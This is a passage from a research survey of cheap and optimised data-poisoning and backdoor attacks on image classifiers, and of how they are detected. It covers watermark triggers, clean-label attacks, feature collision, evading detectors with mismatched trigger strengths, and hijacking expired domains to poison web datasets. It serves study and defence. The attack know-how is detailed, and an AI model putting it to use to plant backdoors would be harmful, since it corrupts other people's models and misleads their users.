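# Cheap and optimised data poisoning of image models, and how it is detected

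## How poisoned images plant a backdoor, and how cost, stealth and success are measured

Data poisoning means altering part of a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wishes. Image models are vulnerable because most developers download public datasets, scrape the web or buy from vendors instead of photographing and labelling their own images. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists all three sources as points where poisoned samples can enter.

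*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of poisoning attack by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate attacks lower the model's accuracy on everything, targeted attacks make it misread one particular test image, and backdoor attacks teach it to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a patch, a faint overlay or a fine texture. Ordinary test images do not contain it, so the model behaves normally on them and testing misses the backdoor.

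Poisons also differ in how much computation they need. A cheap poison follows a fixed rule, such as laying the same faint picture over every chosen image. An optimised poison is computed over many iterations against a surrogate model, which attackers train as a stand-in because they cannot see the victim's model. It is not obvious in advance whether the extra computation makes a poison more successful or better hidden, and finding out requires defining success and concealment.

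### How a classifier comes to rely on a trigger

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class, and the most probable class is its answer. It does this in layers, each of which multiplies the previous layer's output by its weights, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, so layer i produces aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). Training starts from random weights. Each training step runs labelled images through the network, uses a loss function to measure how far the answers are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. This step is repeated many thousands of times.

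An image model's early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to more complex shapes. The last layer before the output produces a vector of the image's features. Two photographs of birds usually lie close together in the space of these vectors, called feature space, even if their pixels have little in common.

This training procedure reinforces any feature that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to the object. Suppose every image with a small white square in its corner is labelled "bird". Responding to the square then lowers the loss just as responding to wings does, and the square is easier to learn because it looks the same every time, so it becomes a shortcut. How strongly the network relies on it depends on what else in the images could explain the label. Images whose labels the network currently gets wrong have the most influence on training,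 so a truck labelled "bird" keeps changing the network's weights until the network links some feature of the image to that label, and the square is the only feature that fits.

The first well-known demonstration was *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker was a firm to which the user had outsourced training, so it could change the training settings and the weights as well as the data, though the attack worked mainly through the data. The researchers began with MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, lit up a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy and changed its label. For all 90 pairings of a source digit with a false one, the trained network gave the false answer on at least 99.91% of test images with the lit pixel. Its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

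Gu and colleagues ran a less artificial test on traffic signs. Using a dataset of 8,612 images, they poisoned a sign detector's training images with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored models classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the unpoisoned model and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored ones. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, a backdoored model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. They also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. A backdoor that is hard to notice from a model's answers on clean images can therefore still leave a trace in its features, which several kinds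 of detector rely on.

### Attack success, clean accuracy and poison rate

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test images, which a careful attacker leaves unchanged. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images from outside the attacker's chosen target class that the model assigns to that class once the trigger is added. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) write it as Pr[f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t], where T adds the trigger to image x, y is the true class and t is the target. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) omit the condition y ≠ t and define the rate over all test images. Under that definition, a model with no backdoor would score about 10% on a ten-class test set by classifying the target-class images correctly.

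The poison rate is the share of training images that are poisoned, calculated over either the whole training set or the target class alone. CIFAR-10, the benchmark behind many of the results in this field, has 50,000 small training photographs, 5,000 in each of ten classes. If twenty poisons are all in the target class, they make up 0.04% of the dataset and 0.4% of that class. A reader who compares one paper's 0.4% with another's 0.04% without checking how each was calculated will think one attack needs ten times as many poisons, when both use twenty.

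### Changed labels and correct labels

Gu and colleagues changed the labels of their poisoned images to the target class, which makes the attack dirty-label. When Turner and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-10, with the attacker now controlling only the data, about 75 poisoned images (0.15% of the dataset) were enough to plant a reliable backdoor.

Dirty-label poisons may be noticed if someone inspects the training data. Turner and colleagues put 100 of them into the 50,000 images, trained an ordinary classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, and ranked the whole training set by how badly the classifier's predictions disagreed with the labels. About 20 of the poisons were among the top 300 images, and a person could plainly see that they were mislabelled. This crude filter and about an hour of inspection would have exposed the attack.

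A clean-label poison avoids this because its label still matches what the image shows. The attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class. This simple version of the attack mostly fails. Turner and colleagues poisoned up to a quarter of a class, 1,250 images, and the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. A picture of a bird labelled "bird" already contains wings and a beak, so the network can get the label right from those. Once it does, the loss is low and training does little to teach it the trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes how mislabelling, by contrast, turns the trigger into a strong shortcut. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in models that handle both images and text, likewise treats clean-label backdoors as generally weaker and stealthier than dirty-label ones.

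Turner and colleagues avoided this problem by making the image content less useful. They altered each poison slightly, so that a separately trained model misclassified it while a person still saw a bird, and then added the trigger. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time on half of the classes. To confirm the mechanism, they checked the network throughout training. It did well on the poisons with the trigger and badly on the same images without it, so it had never learned to classify them by their content. Adding a little random noise to the images also helped the attack, but a lot of noise ruined it. They conjecture that an image with no clear content teaches the network only a weak link between trigger and label, whereas at test time the trigger has to override a clear picture of something else.

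Poisoning too many images can also expose the attack. When all 5,000 images of a class were poisoned, the model relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified the whole class without it. Any check of accuracy on clean images would catch this.

### Stealth

Researchers use the word for at least three properties, and a poison can have any of them without the others.

One form of stealth is invisibility to people. Papers usually control it with a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. A watermark trigger also aims to be invisible, but does so by being blended over the whole image at low opacity. "Watermark" here means only an overlay that serves as a trigger. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) uses the word differently. It discusses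 marks that owners use to prove that a dataset is theirs, and proposes marks that let authorised users recognise that a dataset contains poison.

Whether a poisoned image matches its label is separate from whether its trigger is visible. Turner and colleagues ran their first clean-label tests with a fully visible black-and-white pattern in the corner of correctly labelled pictures. A truck with a faint overlay and the label "bird" has an invisible trigger but an obviously wrong label. How much label consistency matters depends on whether anyone inspects the data. Hardly anyone inspects the enormous datasets scraped from the web, so an attacker may not need consistent labels there.

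The remaining property is being statistically unremarkable, meaning no automated measurement can distinguish the poisons from clean images. An invisible trigger does not guarantee this. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that attacks with invisible triggers can stand out more in feature space than BadNets, which uses a visible patch.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest measurement so far, testing ten attacks on four datasets and looking for traces in the images, the features and the network's weights. No family of attacks was stealthy in all three. Patches and overlays changed the images little or moderately but left large traces in the features and weights. Clean-label attacks changed the images a lot but left small traces in the weights. Some attacks, including the clean-label attack Narcissus,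 use a stronger trigger at test time than in training, so their measured stealth depends on whether one examines the training or the test images. An attack can also look stealthy merely because it failed and the model never learned the backdoor.

### What a detector's error rates mean in practice

A detector uses such traces to decide whether each image is poisoned. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned images it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images it flags by mistake. A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 2% flags 95 of every 100 poisoned images and 2 of every 100 clean ones.

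A detector that catches 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones is much less useful when poisons are rare. If 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned, it flags 19 of them along with about 1,000 clean images, so only about one in 54 flagged images is a poison. If the attacker instead poisons 5% of the dataset, or 2,500 images, the same detector flags 2,375 poisons and 950 clean images, so most of the flagged images are poisons. Detection results at high poison rates are therefore weak evidence of how a method would perform against an attack that needs only a handful of images.

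How much a thousand false alarms matter depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. A defender who deletes them all loses 2% of the clean data, which many developers could accept. Checking each one by hand is tedious for CIFAR-10 and impractical for a dataset of 400 million images, where an FPR of 2% means eight million false alarms.

### Cost

Cost also has several meanings, the plainest of which is computing time. Cinà and colleagues contrast the predefined patch of BadNets, which takes almost no computing time, with later attacks that must solve a demanding optimisation problem to compute a separate invisible trigger for every image. They conclude that the simple attacks suit an attacker short of time or resources.

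Knowledge and access are harder to quantify. A fixed patch requires almost no knowledge of the victim's model, but the dirty-label version requires the ability to set labels. An optimised attack may leave the labels unchanged but need a surrogate model and data resembling the victim's to train it on. *Checkerboard* compares eleven clean-label attacks, of which nine involve some learning by the attacker and eight also need data.

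Finally, using more poisoned images makes an attack harder, because the attacker must place each one and a defender might find it. The table uses figures from Tajalli and colleagues for a rough comparison of attack success rates, in per cent, when 0.3% of the training images are poisoned.

| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | changed | 100 | 99.8 | 94.0 | 86.7 |
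| Blend (fixed overlay) | changed | 94.8 | 88.6 | 84.2 | 73.5 |
| Narcissus (optimised trigger) | correct | 98.9 | 33.1 | 99.0 | 13.6 |

The patch, which requires no computation, does well on all four datasets. The optimised trigger matches it on two of them without changing any labels, but does badly on the other two. Tajalli and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking, because the attacks assume attackers with different capabilities. But the table does suggest that the computation here serves largely to make up for leaving the labels unchanged, and that it does not always succeed.

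### Getting the images into a dataset

All these attacks require the attacker to place images in somebody else's training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this is easy even for the largest datasets. Such datasets are usually published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the listed domains have since expired, and anyone who buys one can choose what later users download from it. They calculated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned web images. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

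The researchers bought a few domains to count visitors, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. An attacker who buys domains cannot alter the captions, but can choose domains with suitable captions and then swap the images. This creates the same mismatch between image and caption as a dirty-label poison, without changing any label. In a private simulation on LAION-400M, swapping 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) made the trained model misclassify one chosen image in 60% of trials. That was a targeted attack, so the figure does not carry over directly to backdoors.

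To check whether anyone had already done this, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed both owner and images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, an older dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one domain that clearly fitted, and its new owner was serving advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M.

The deliberate contamination reported since then has taken other forms. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a protest on the art site ArtStation, where users uploaded images reading "NoAI" to taint the training data of image generators. The protest was public and planted no trigger. The newer evidence concerns text. Nolan (2025), in *Fortune*, reported an experiment by Anthropic and two British institutes in which 250 documents, a tiny share of the training data, were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) presents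 early evidence of state-adjacent propaganda in AI training data.

Part of the gap closed after Carlini and colleagues alerted the maintainers. Six of the datasets began to publish cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that change if any byte of the image changes, and the most popular download tool can now check them. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Checking hashes also loses a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash. Most of the mismatches seem to have arisen because sites had resized or re-encoded the images. A hash also cannot reveal that an image was already poisoned when the maintainers first recorded it, so to catch those images a defender has to examine the images themselves or the model trained on them.

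## Faint watermarks blended into training images

A defender who looks through the training images will probably notice a yellow square stuck to a stop sign, but is less likely to notice a faint watermark used as a trigger. Blending in the watermark takes only one line of arithmetic per pixel. How faint it can be, and how many images have to carry it, depends on the pattern, the labels and what the attacker does at test time.

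### Watermarks on face photographs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tried this on face recognition systems, which some companies use to control entry to buildings. Their attacker wants the system to mistake anyone who presents the trigger for one particular person, such as an employee with access to most rooms. The attacker knows nothing about the model or the existing training images, but can slip a few labelled photographs into the training set, as an insider on the data collection team might. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the method as one of the efforts after BadNets to make triggers imperceptible and use fewer poisoned images.

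The blending formula for each pixel is

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x,

where x is the pixel's value in the original image, k is its value in the watermark and α is the opacity, between 0 and 1. Take a pixel with a value of 120 under a watermark pixel with a value of 240, at opacity 0.1. The new value is 0.1 × 240 + 0.9 × 120 = 24 + 108 = 132. The change is always α(k − x), here 12, so it is largest where the watermark differs most from the picture beneath it. At opacity 0.1 no pixel can change by more than 25.5, and at 0.02 none can change by more than about 5, which would fit inside a perturbation budget of 8/255.

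Chen and colleagues used two watermarks. One was a cartoon of Hello Kitty, and the other was noise, with every pixel value drawn at random from 0 to 255. At opacity 0.2 they could plainly see the cartoon on a face, but the noise was still hard to notice.

Their dataset consisted of about 600,000 video frames showing 1,283 people. They blended the watermark into between 115 and 1,154 further face images, labelled all of these as one randomly chosen person, and trained a network from scratch on the resulting dataset. To test the backdoor, they blended the same watermark into clean face images. They counted a success only if the network classified an image as the target person with a probability above 0.85, a stricter standard than most later papers apply. The table gives some of the success rates in per cent.

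| Watermark | Opacity in training | Opacity at test time | 115 poisons | 577 poisons | 1,154 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.1 | 37.3 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.2 | 83.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 14.2 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.7 | 75.0 | 93.2 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97.4 | 99.97 | 100 |

The attack succeeded more often with more poisoned images or a stronger watermark at test time. The cartoon watermark worked when blended into training images at a tenth of the opacity used for the noise watermark. Accuracy on clean images was 97.83% without poisoning and stayed above 97% with up to 577 poisoned images, but fell to 95.59% in the worst case with 1,154. Blending in a different pattern never triggered the backdoor.

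The 115 poisons make up only about 0.02% of the dataset, but that figure makes the attack look smaller than it was. The dataset has 600,000 images of 1,283 people, or about 470 per person, so if 115 poisons are added to an average person's folder, about a fifth of the images with that person's name are poisons. The training procedure also drew the same number of images for every person in each pass through the data, so a small folder counted as much as a large one.

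Chen and colleagues also tested whether it helps to start from a network that someone else has already trained on clean faces. They retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. This made the cartoon watermark less effective, needing 1,154 poisons to reach 92.7% attack success, but made the noise watermark far more effective, needing only 11 to reach 99.86%. A defender who does not know the pattern therefore cannot rely on a clean network for protection.

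They also restricted the blending to a pair of glasses. The poisons showed faces with sunglasses at opacity 0.2, and at test time the glasses were fully opaque, as if the attacker were wearing them. With purple sunglasses, 57 poisons were enough for a success rate above 90%. Black-framed reading glasses in their largest size, which cover less of the face, reached only 7.25% with the same number of poisons. A simple defence that removed the 5% of training images whose pixels lay furthest from the average image caught none of the sunglasses poisons. The researchers did not report the same check for watermarks that cover the whole image.

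### What faintness costs

Chen and colleagues tried only two training opacities for each watermark. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, varied opacity over a wider range in 432 training runs. They took three networks already trained on a large public dataset (ResNet-50, NASNet and the smaller NASNet-Mobile) and trained them further on either CIFAR-10 or Flowers, a set of 4,242 larger photographs of five kinds of flower.

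One of their two overlays was a pattern of grey stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly across the image. The other, which they called low-variance, takes more preparation because the attacker must first find the directions in which the dataset's images vary least, then build a pattern from them. To make each poison, the researchers added the overlay to an image from another class, gave it the target label and used it to replace an image of the target class, which kept class sizes the same. They poisoned 5% or 10% of the target class, and their targets were the classes that had proved hardest to attack, trucks in CIFAR-10 and roses in Flowers.

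Raising the opacity could make the backdoor much more effective, and the attack worked best when people could clearly see the overlay. An attacker who wants a watermark to pass inspection therefore has to accept a lower success rate, use more poisoned images, or both.

The success rate of these faint overlays depends heavily on the data. In a separate set of runs covering every target class, Truong and colleagues set each overlay to the highest opacity they could use before the change to the image became completely apparent. This was 0.1 for the stripes and 0.5 for the low-variance pattern. With 10% of the target class poisoned, the stripes succeeded on 63% to 90% of CIFAR-10 test images, depending on the network, but on only 14% to 24% of the Flowers images. The low-variance pattern succeeded on 6% to 55% of CIFAR-10 images and 6% to 26% of Flowers images. A small, clearly visible black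 square succeeded on 67% to 74% and 33% to 75% respectively. On the larger Flowers photographs, then, the attack lost most of its success when the trigger was hidden from people. The small size of the Flowers dataset may explain part of this, since 10% of a class is fewer than 100 images.

The two cut-offs also show that opacity is a poor measure of visibility. Stripes were at the edge of being obvious at an opacity of 0.1, and the low-variance pattern at 0.5. Similarly, Chen and colleagues could see a cartoon at 0.2 but could not see noise at the same opacity. Reporting that a watermark has 10% opacity therefore does not establish that it is hard to see.

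Truong and colleagues then trained the poisoned models a little further on a smaller set of clean images. For both overlays at the fixed opacities, this cut the attack's success rate to 8% or less without harming accuracy, but it did not always work when the overlay was more opaque. They therefore recommend that a defence include a way to catch obvious poisons as well as subtle ones, since even a few very visible poisons could go unnoticed in a large dataset.

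### Different strengths in training and at test time

An attacker can use a faint watermark in the training images and a strong one in the images given to the finished model, because the people who check the training set do not usually see the second group. Chen and colleagues had done this, but most later experiments used the same trigger in training and testing. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested combinations of training and test strength for seven kinds of attack on four datasets.

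Their results for the Hello Kitty watermark on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned, include the following success rates in per cent.

| Opacity in training | Tested at 0.05 | Tested at 0.1 | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 37.9 |
| 0.05 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 94.1 | 88.5 |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 89.9 | 99.8 | 99.98 |
| 0.2 | 11.0 | 21.1 | 99.4 | 100 |
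| 0.3 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 56.2 | 99.9 |

The calculation appears to include test images from the target class, so a rate of about 10% means the watermark has no effect. A model trained with the watermark at opacity 0.3 almost always responds to it at 0.3, about half the time at 0.2 and not at all at 0.1. A model trained with it at 0.1 responds at 0.1 and at higher opacities. A model trained with it at 0.01 barely learns it.

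The asymmetry arises because training uses only clean images and images with a watermark of one fixed strength. If that watermark is strong, the two groups are far apart, and the network can achieve a low loss with a decision boundary almost anywhere between them. Nothing in training makes it respond to a weaker watermark. If the training watermark is faint, the boundary has to lie close to the clean images, so a stronger watermark falls even further on the target side.

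Measurements inside the network fit this account. Lin and colleagues identified the neurons that carried a backdoor triggered by a square patch, then recorded their activity while varying the patch's opacity at test time. Activity rose steadily with opacity. When the test patch was much fainter than the one used in training, the neurons responded to triggered images much as they did to clean ones.

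Compression, resizing and changes in lighting can weaken a trigger before it reaches the model, so it may be fainter than the one in training even if the attacker didn't intend a mismatch. Lin and colleagues imitated a watermark in the physical world with translucent pink plastic sheets of different opacities. The backdoor worked only when the trigger was stronger than the one in training.

An attacker can get round the problem by using two opacities in training. Lin and colleagues showed this for a square patch on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned. They tested each model at opacities from 0.1 to 1.0 and recorded its worst result. This was 10.61% when training used a single opacity, and 92.77% when half the poisoned images had a patch at 0.7 and half had one at 0.1. The paper's abstract attributes the higher figure to mixing 1.0 and 0.1, but the detailed results give only 66.98% for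 that pair. Either gain is large, which is surprising because patches at 0.1 were too faint to plant a backdoor on their own. The strong patches seem to teach the network the pattern, and the faint ones then extend the range of opacities it responds to. The experiment used patches, so it is only indirect evidence about watermarks.

Lin and colleagues found that using a weaker trigger in training than at test time also made poisons much harder to find in the training data. For the Hello Kitty watermark, a detector that looks for an unusual group of images within a class caught 88% of the poisons when the watermark was strong and about 54% when it was weaker. A detector based on how quickly the network learns each image caught 95% with the strong watermark and less than 1% with a weaker one. The attack still succeeded about 94% of the time in both of the weaker cases. Published detection rates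 for watermark attacks therefore mean little unless they come with the strength of the watermark in the training images.

Detectors that examine the trained model did better against faint triggers. Some try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, and in tests with square patches this was easier when the training patch had been weak, presumably because such a model responds to a wider range of patterns. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest combining checks on the data, the model and incoming images. They warn that the checks can interfere with one another, since an incomplete clean-up of the data may leave a weaker backdoor that the next check misses.

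### Watermarks on correctly labelled images

All of these poisoned images had false labels, which an inspector could spot however faint the watermark was. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) removed this weakness with a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. The trigger is a fixed pattern added to the whole image, and other researchers call the attack SIG, short for signal.

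The best-known version adds a sine wave, v = Δ sin(2πjf/m), to every pixel in column j of an image with m columns, where Δ is the strength and f is the number of waves across the image. With Δ = 20 and f = 6, the image becomes alternately lighter and darker six times from left to right, and no pixel changes by more than 20 out of 255. Barni and colleagues added the wave to traffic signs and described it as almost, but not perfectly, invisible. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, they used a simpler pattern, a ramp that brightens the dark background slightly from left to right. The ramp failed on traffic signs because the network could not detect it against their busier texture.

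As with a patch, the network learns the pattern much more slowly when the labels are correct, because it can already predict the label "7" from the digit's shape. The attacker therefore has to mark many images, but if nearly every 7 carries the pattern, the network may fail to recognise 7s without it. As Barni and colleagues put it, the network must learn to treat the pattern as sufficient but not necessary for the target class.

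The attack required marking 20% to 40% of the target class, or about 1,200 to 2,400 digits. With the digit 4 as the target, marking 20% of the class gave a success rate of 23%, and marking 40% gave 69%. Doubling the strength of the ramp at test time raised these rates to 34% and 88%. The digit 2 was an easier target, with a success rate of 77% when 20% of the class was marked. Below 20%, the attack quickly stopped working. The models still classified clean digits with more than 97% accuracy.

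Barni and colleagues contrast this with attacks that change the labels, which they say need only 1% to 4%. They do not specify whether that is a share of the class or of the whole dataset. Since 20% to 40% of one MNIST class is only 2% to 4% of the whole dataset, the two requirements could be much closer than they look. Truong and colleagues provide a better comparison. They used the same kind of sine wave on CIFAR-10 with changed labels, and found it extremely effective on NASNet when only 2% of the target class was poisoned. The datasets and signal strengths differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. The gap also agrees with what Turner and colleagues found for patches.

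On traffic signs, Barni and colleagues added the wave to 20% of the target class, about 200 images, and the network learned it. But in many cases they had to make the wave considerably stronger at test time to change the network's answer, and marking a larger share of the class hardly helped. Signs that already resembled the target were the easiest to misclassify, so the network mistook other speed limit signs for a 50 sign more readily than it did warning signs.

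A fixed watermark takes little computation whether or not the poisoned images are correctly labelled, but with correct labels the attacker needs more of them. Attackers can reduce the number needed by choosing which images to mark, or by using more computation to craft the poisons. Some optimised attacks also use a watermark. Poison Frogs, for example, moves its poisons towards a chosen test image in feature space, and can also overlay a faint copy of that image on them.

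### Whether inspectors notice

Chen and colleagues and Truong and colleagues judged for themselves what people would notice. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, asked other people, though about a different kind of poison. Their attacker wants an image generator to put a company's logo into its pictures, and so publishes a training set in which the logo appears repeatedly but the captions do not mention it. A generator trained on these images then adds the logo to new pictures in response to ordinary requests, such as one for a backpack on a sunny hill.

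This attack needs no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense. It also requires poisoning a large share of the training images. When every image in a training set of general pictures contained the logo, it appeared in 45% of the generated images, and when a quarter of them contained it, it appeared in 10.5%. Adding a trigger made the attack far more efficient. When only 5% of the training images contained the logo and their captions included a common phrase such as "4K, high quality", the logo appeared in 45.5% of the images generated with that phrase.

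Jang and colleagues "blended in" the logos by a method very different from Chen and colleagues' formula. They first trained an image generator to draw the logo. They then had it find a place where the logo would look natural, and repaint that part of the picture until the logo matched the surrounding style and surface. The resulting logo is clearly visible but looks like part of the original picture, such as an emblem on a bag. This takes much more computation than an overlay, but none of the computation is tailored to a particular victim's model, and the method worked on three different generators.

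In the inspection study, each participant looked at 25 poisoned images mixed with 25 originals, one at a time. The researchers asked participants to imagine they were choosing training data and warned them that some images had been manipulated. Participants could accept an image or reject it and give a reason. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test with logos of similar size pasted at random positions. The participants easily detected the pasted logos but rarely flagged the blended ones as manipulated.

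GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, did little better when given the same instructions. It rejected slightly more of the blended images than people did, but it rejected untouched originals at nearly the same rate, so its answers barely distinguished the two.

These results probably make the attack look somewhat more effective than it is. Jang and colleagues left out pictures in which the logo repeatedly failed to look realistic, and they favoured visually complex pictures, where an extra detail is easier to miss. However, an attacker could make the same choices, and the inspectors had received a warning that few people who download a dataset would get.

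The inspectors' main handicap was that they saw one image at a time. A small emblem on a backpack becomes suspicious only when it also appears on a mug, a wall and a boat. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about several images together, it could pick out the repeated logo, and it then kept finding the logo in later images. They gave examples of this but no detection rate, and left a version efficient enough for whole datasets to future work. A watermark trigger has the same weakness in principle, because the attacker has to repeat one pattern across many images for the network to learn it.

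## Poisons matched to another class in feature space

An attacker can change where correctly labelled images lie in feature space instead of adding a watermark to them. A picture that people see as a dog can then have nearly the same features as a picture of a fish. A network that learns to label the altered picture "dog" may start to label the fish "dog" too.

### Feature collision

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method under the name feature collision. The attack has no trigger. The attacker picks one test image, the target, and wants the finished model to misclassify only that image. This suits attackers who cannot alter the model's input at test time, for example because a guard watches the face recognition camera. An attacker who controlled the labels could add a copy of the target with a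 false label, but without that control the attacker has to compute a poison image.

The attacker starts with a base image b, taken from the class they want the target to be mistaken for, and searches for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where t is the target and f(x) is the network's feature vector for x. The first term is small when the poison's features are close to the target's. The second is small when its pixels are close to those of the base image, and β sets how much that matters.

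The search alternates between two steps. The first calculates how changing each pixel would affect the distance between the features, then shifts every pixel slightly to reduce that distance. The second moves each pixel part of the way back towards its value in the base image, b. The new value is (x̂ + λβb)/(1 + λβ), where x̂ is the value after the first step, λ is the step size and β sets how strongly the pixel is pulled back. Suppose λβ is 0.25 and the first step has raised a pixel from 100, its base value, to 110. The second step lowers it to (110 + 25)/1.25 = 108. After enough repetitions, the features have moved a long way although the pixels have hardly changed, because networks are very sensitive to small changes coordinated across many pixels.

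An example with two features shows how such a poison affects the target. Typical dogs lie at (3, 0), typical fish lie at (−3, 0), and the network answers "dog" whenever the first feature is above zero. The target is an unusual fish at (−1, 3), and the attacker has moved a dog picture to (−0.9, 3). The network classifies this poison as a fish, but its label is "dog", so training has to change the rule. One rule that fits all the training images is to answer "dog" whenever the first feature plus 0.4 times the second is above zero. The poison now scores −0.9 + 1.2 = 0.3 and is classified as a dog, while typical dogs and fish still score 3 and −3. But the target scores −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, so it is also classified as a dog. The boundary between the classes has turned by about 22 degrees, and training does not correct the error on the target because the target is not in the training set.

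Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network already trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. They froze all its layers except the last, which they retrained to tell dogs from fish using 900 images of each. For each of 1,099 test images, they made one poison targeting that image and retrained the layer. Every attack succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. On average, accuracy on the test set fell by 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, and the boundary between the classes turned by 23 degrees. Even when no pixel could change by more than 2 out of 255, the attack succeeded every time.

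The setting strongly favoured the attacker. The retrained layer had 2,048 weights but was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a perfect success rate is not generally possible.

### When the whole network is trained

The attack is much harder if the victim trains all the layers. Shafahi and colleagues took a small network already trained on CIFAR-10, added a poisoned frog image with almost the same features as an airplane image, and continued training every layer. Afterwards, the poison's features were back among those of the frogs, the airplane's were still among those of the airplanes, and the decision boundary had barely moved.

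The poison had resembled an airplane only because of small flaws in how the network's early layers processed its pixels. Training on the same image with the label "frog" corrected those flaws and so removed the resemblance. If the network is frozen, training cannot correct them and can fit the poison only by moving the boundary.

To keep the poison and the target close in feature space, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target airplane into each base image before optimising it. The blending formula was the same as for a watermark trigger, and the traces of the airplane made the poison harder for the network to separate from the target. They also used about 50 poisons made from different base images, so that the network would have to separate the target from all of them at once. When the attack worked, the decision boundary still hardly moved, but training pulled the target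 along with the poisons into the wrong class. Unlike with a watermark trigger, the attacker does not have to add anything to the test image.

With 50 poisons (0.1% of CIFAR-10) and the watermark at 30% opacity, the network mistook a chosen bird for a dog in about 60% of trials. It mistook randomly chosen airplanes for frogs 53% of the time. The rate rose to 70% for the 50 airplanes that it had classified correctly but with the least confidence. Such outliers have few training images of their own class nearby in feature space, so changing how the network classifies them has little effect on other images.

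It is unclear how much of this success came from the optimisation and how much from the watermark. Shafahi and colleagues removed one component at a time and found that the attack failed without the optimisation, without the watermark, or when all the poisons came from one base image. But they illustrated this with only one airplane, which is weak evidence. The watermark also made the poisons easier to notice. At 30% opacity, the watermark was often hard to recognise, though the frogs looked less clean than the dogs. At 50%, it was plainly visible.

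### Keeping a patch out of the training data

Feature collision affects one image per attack. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) turned it into a backdoor by replacing the single target with many images that carry a patch. The attacker chooses a source class, such as coffeepots, and a target class, such as Scottish deerhounds. Each poison looks like an ordinary deerhound and has the correct label, but its features resemble those of a coffeepot with the patch on it. The patch never appears in the training data, so an inspector cannot find it there. At test time, the attacker pastes the patch onto a new picture of a coffeepot to make the model classify it as a deerhound.

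The attacker optimises many poisons together so that the backdoor works on unseen images and with the patch in any position. Each round starts with a new random sample of source images, with the patch pasted at random positions. The algorithm pairs each poison with the patched image nearest to it in feature space, changes the poison's pixels slightly to bring their features closer, and clips any pixel change that exceeds the perturbation budget.

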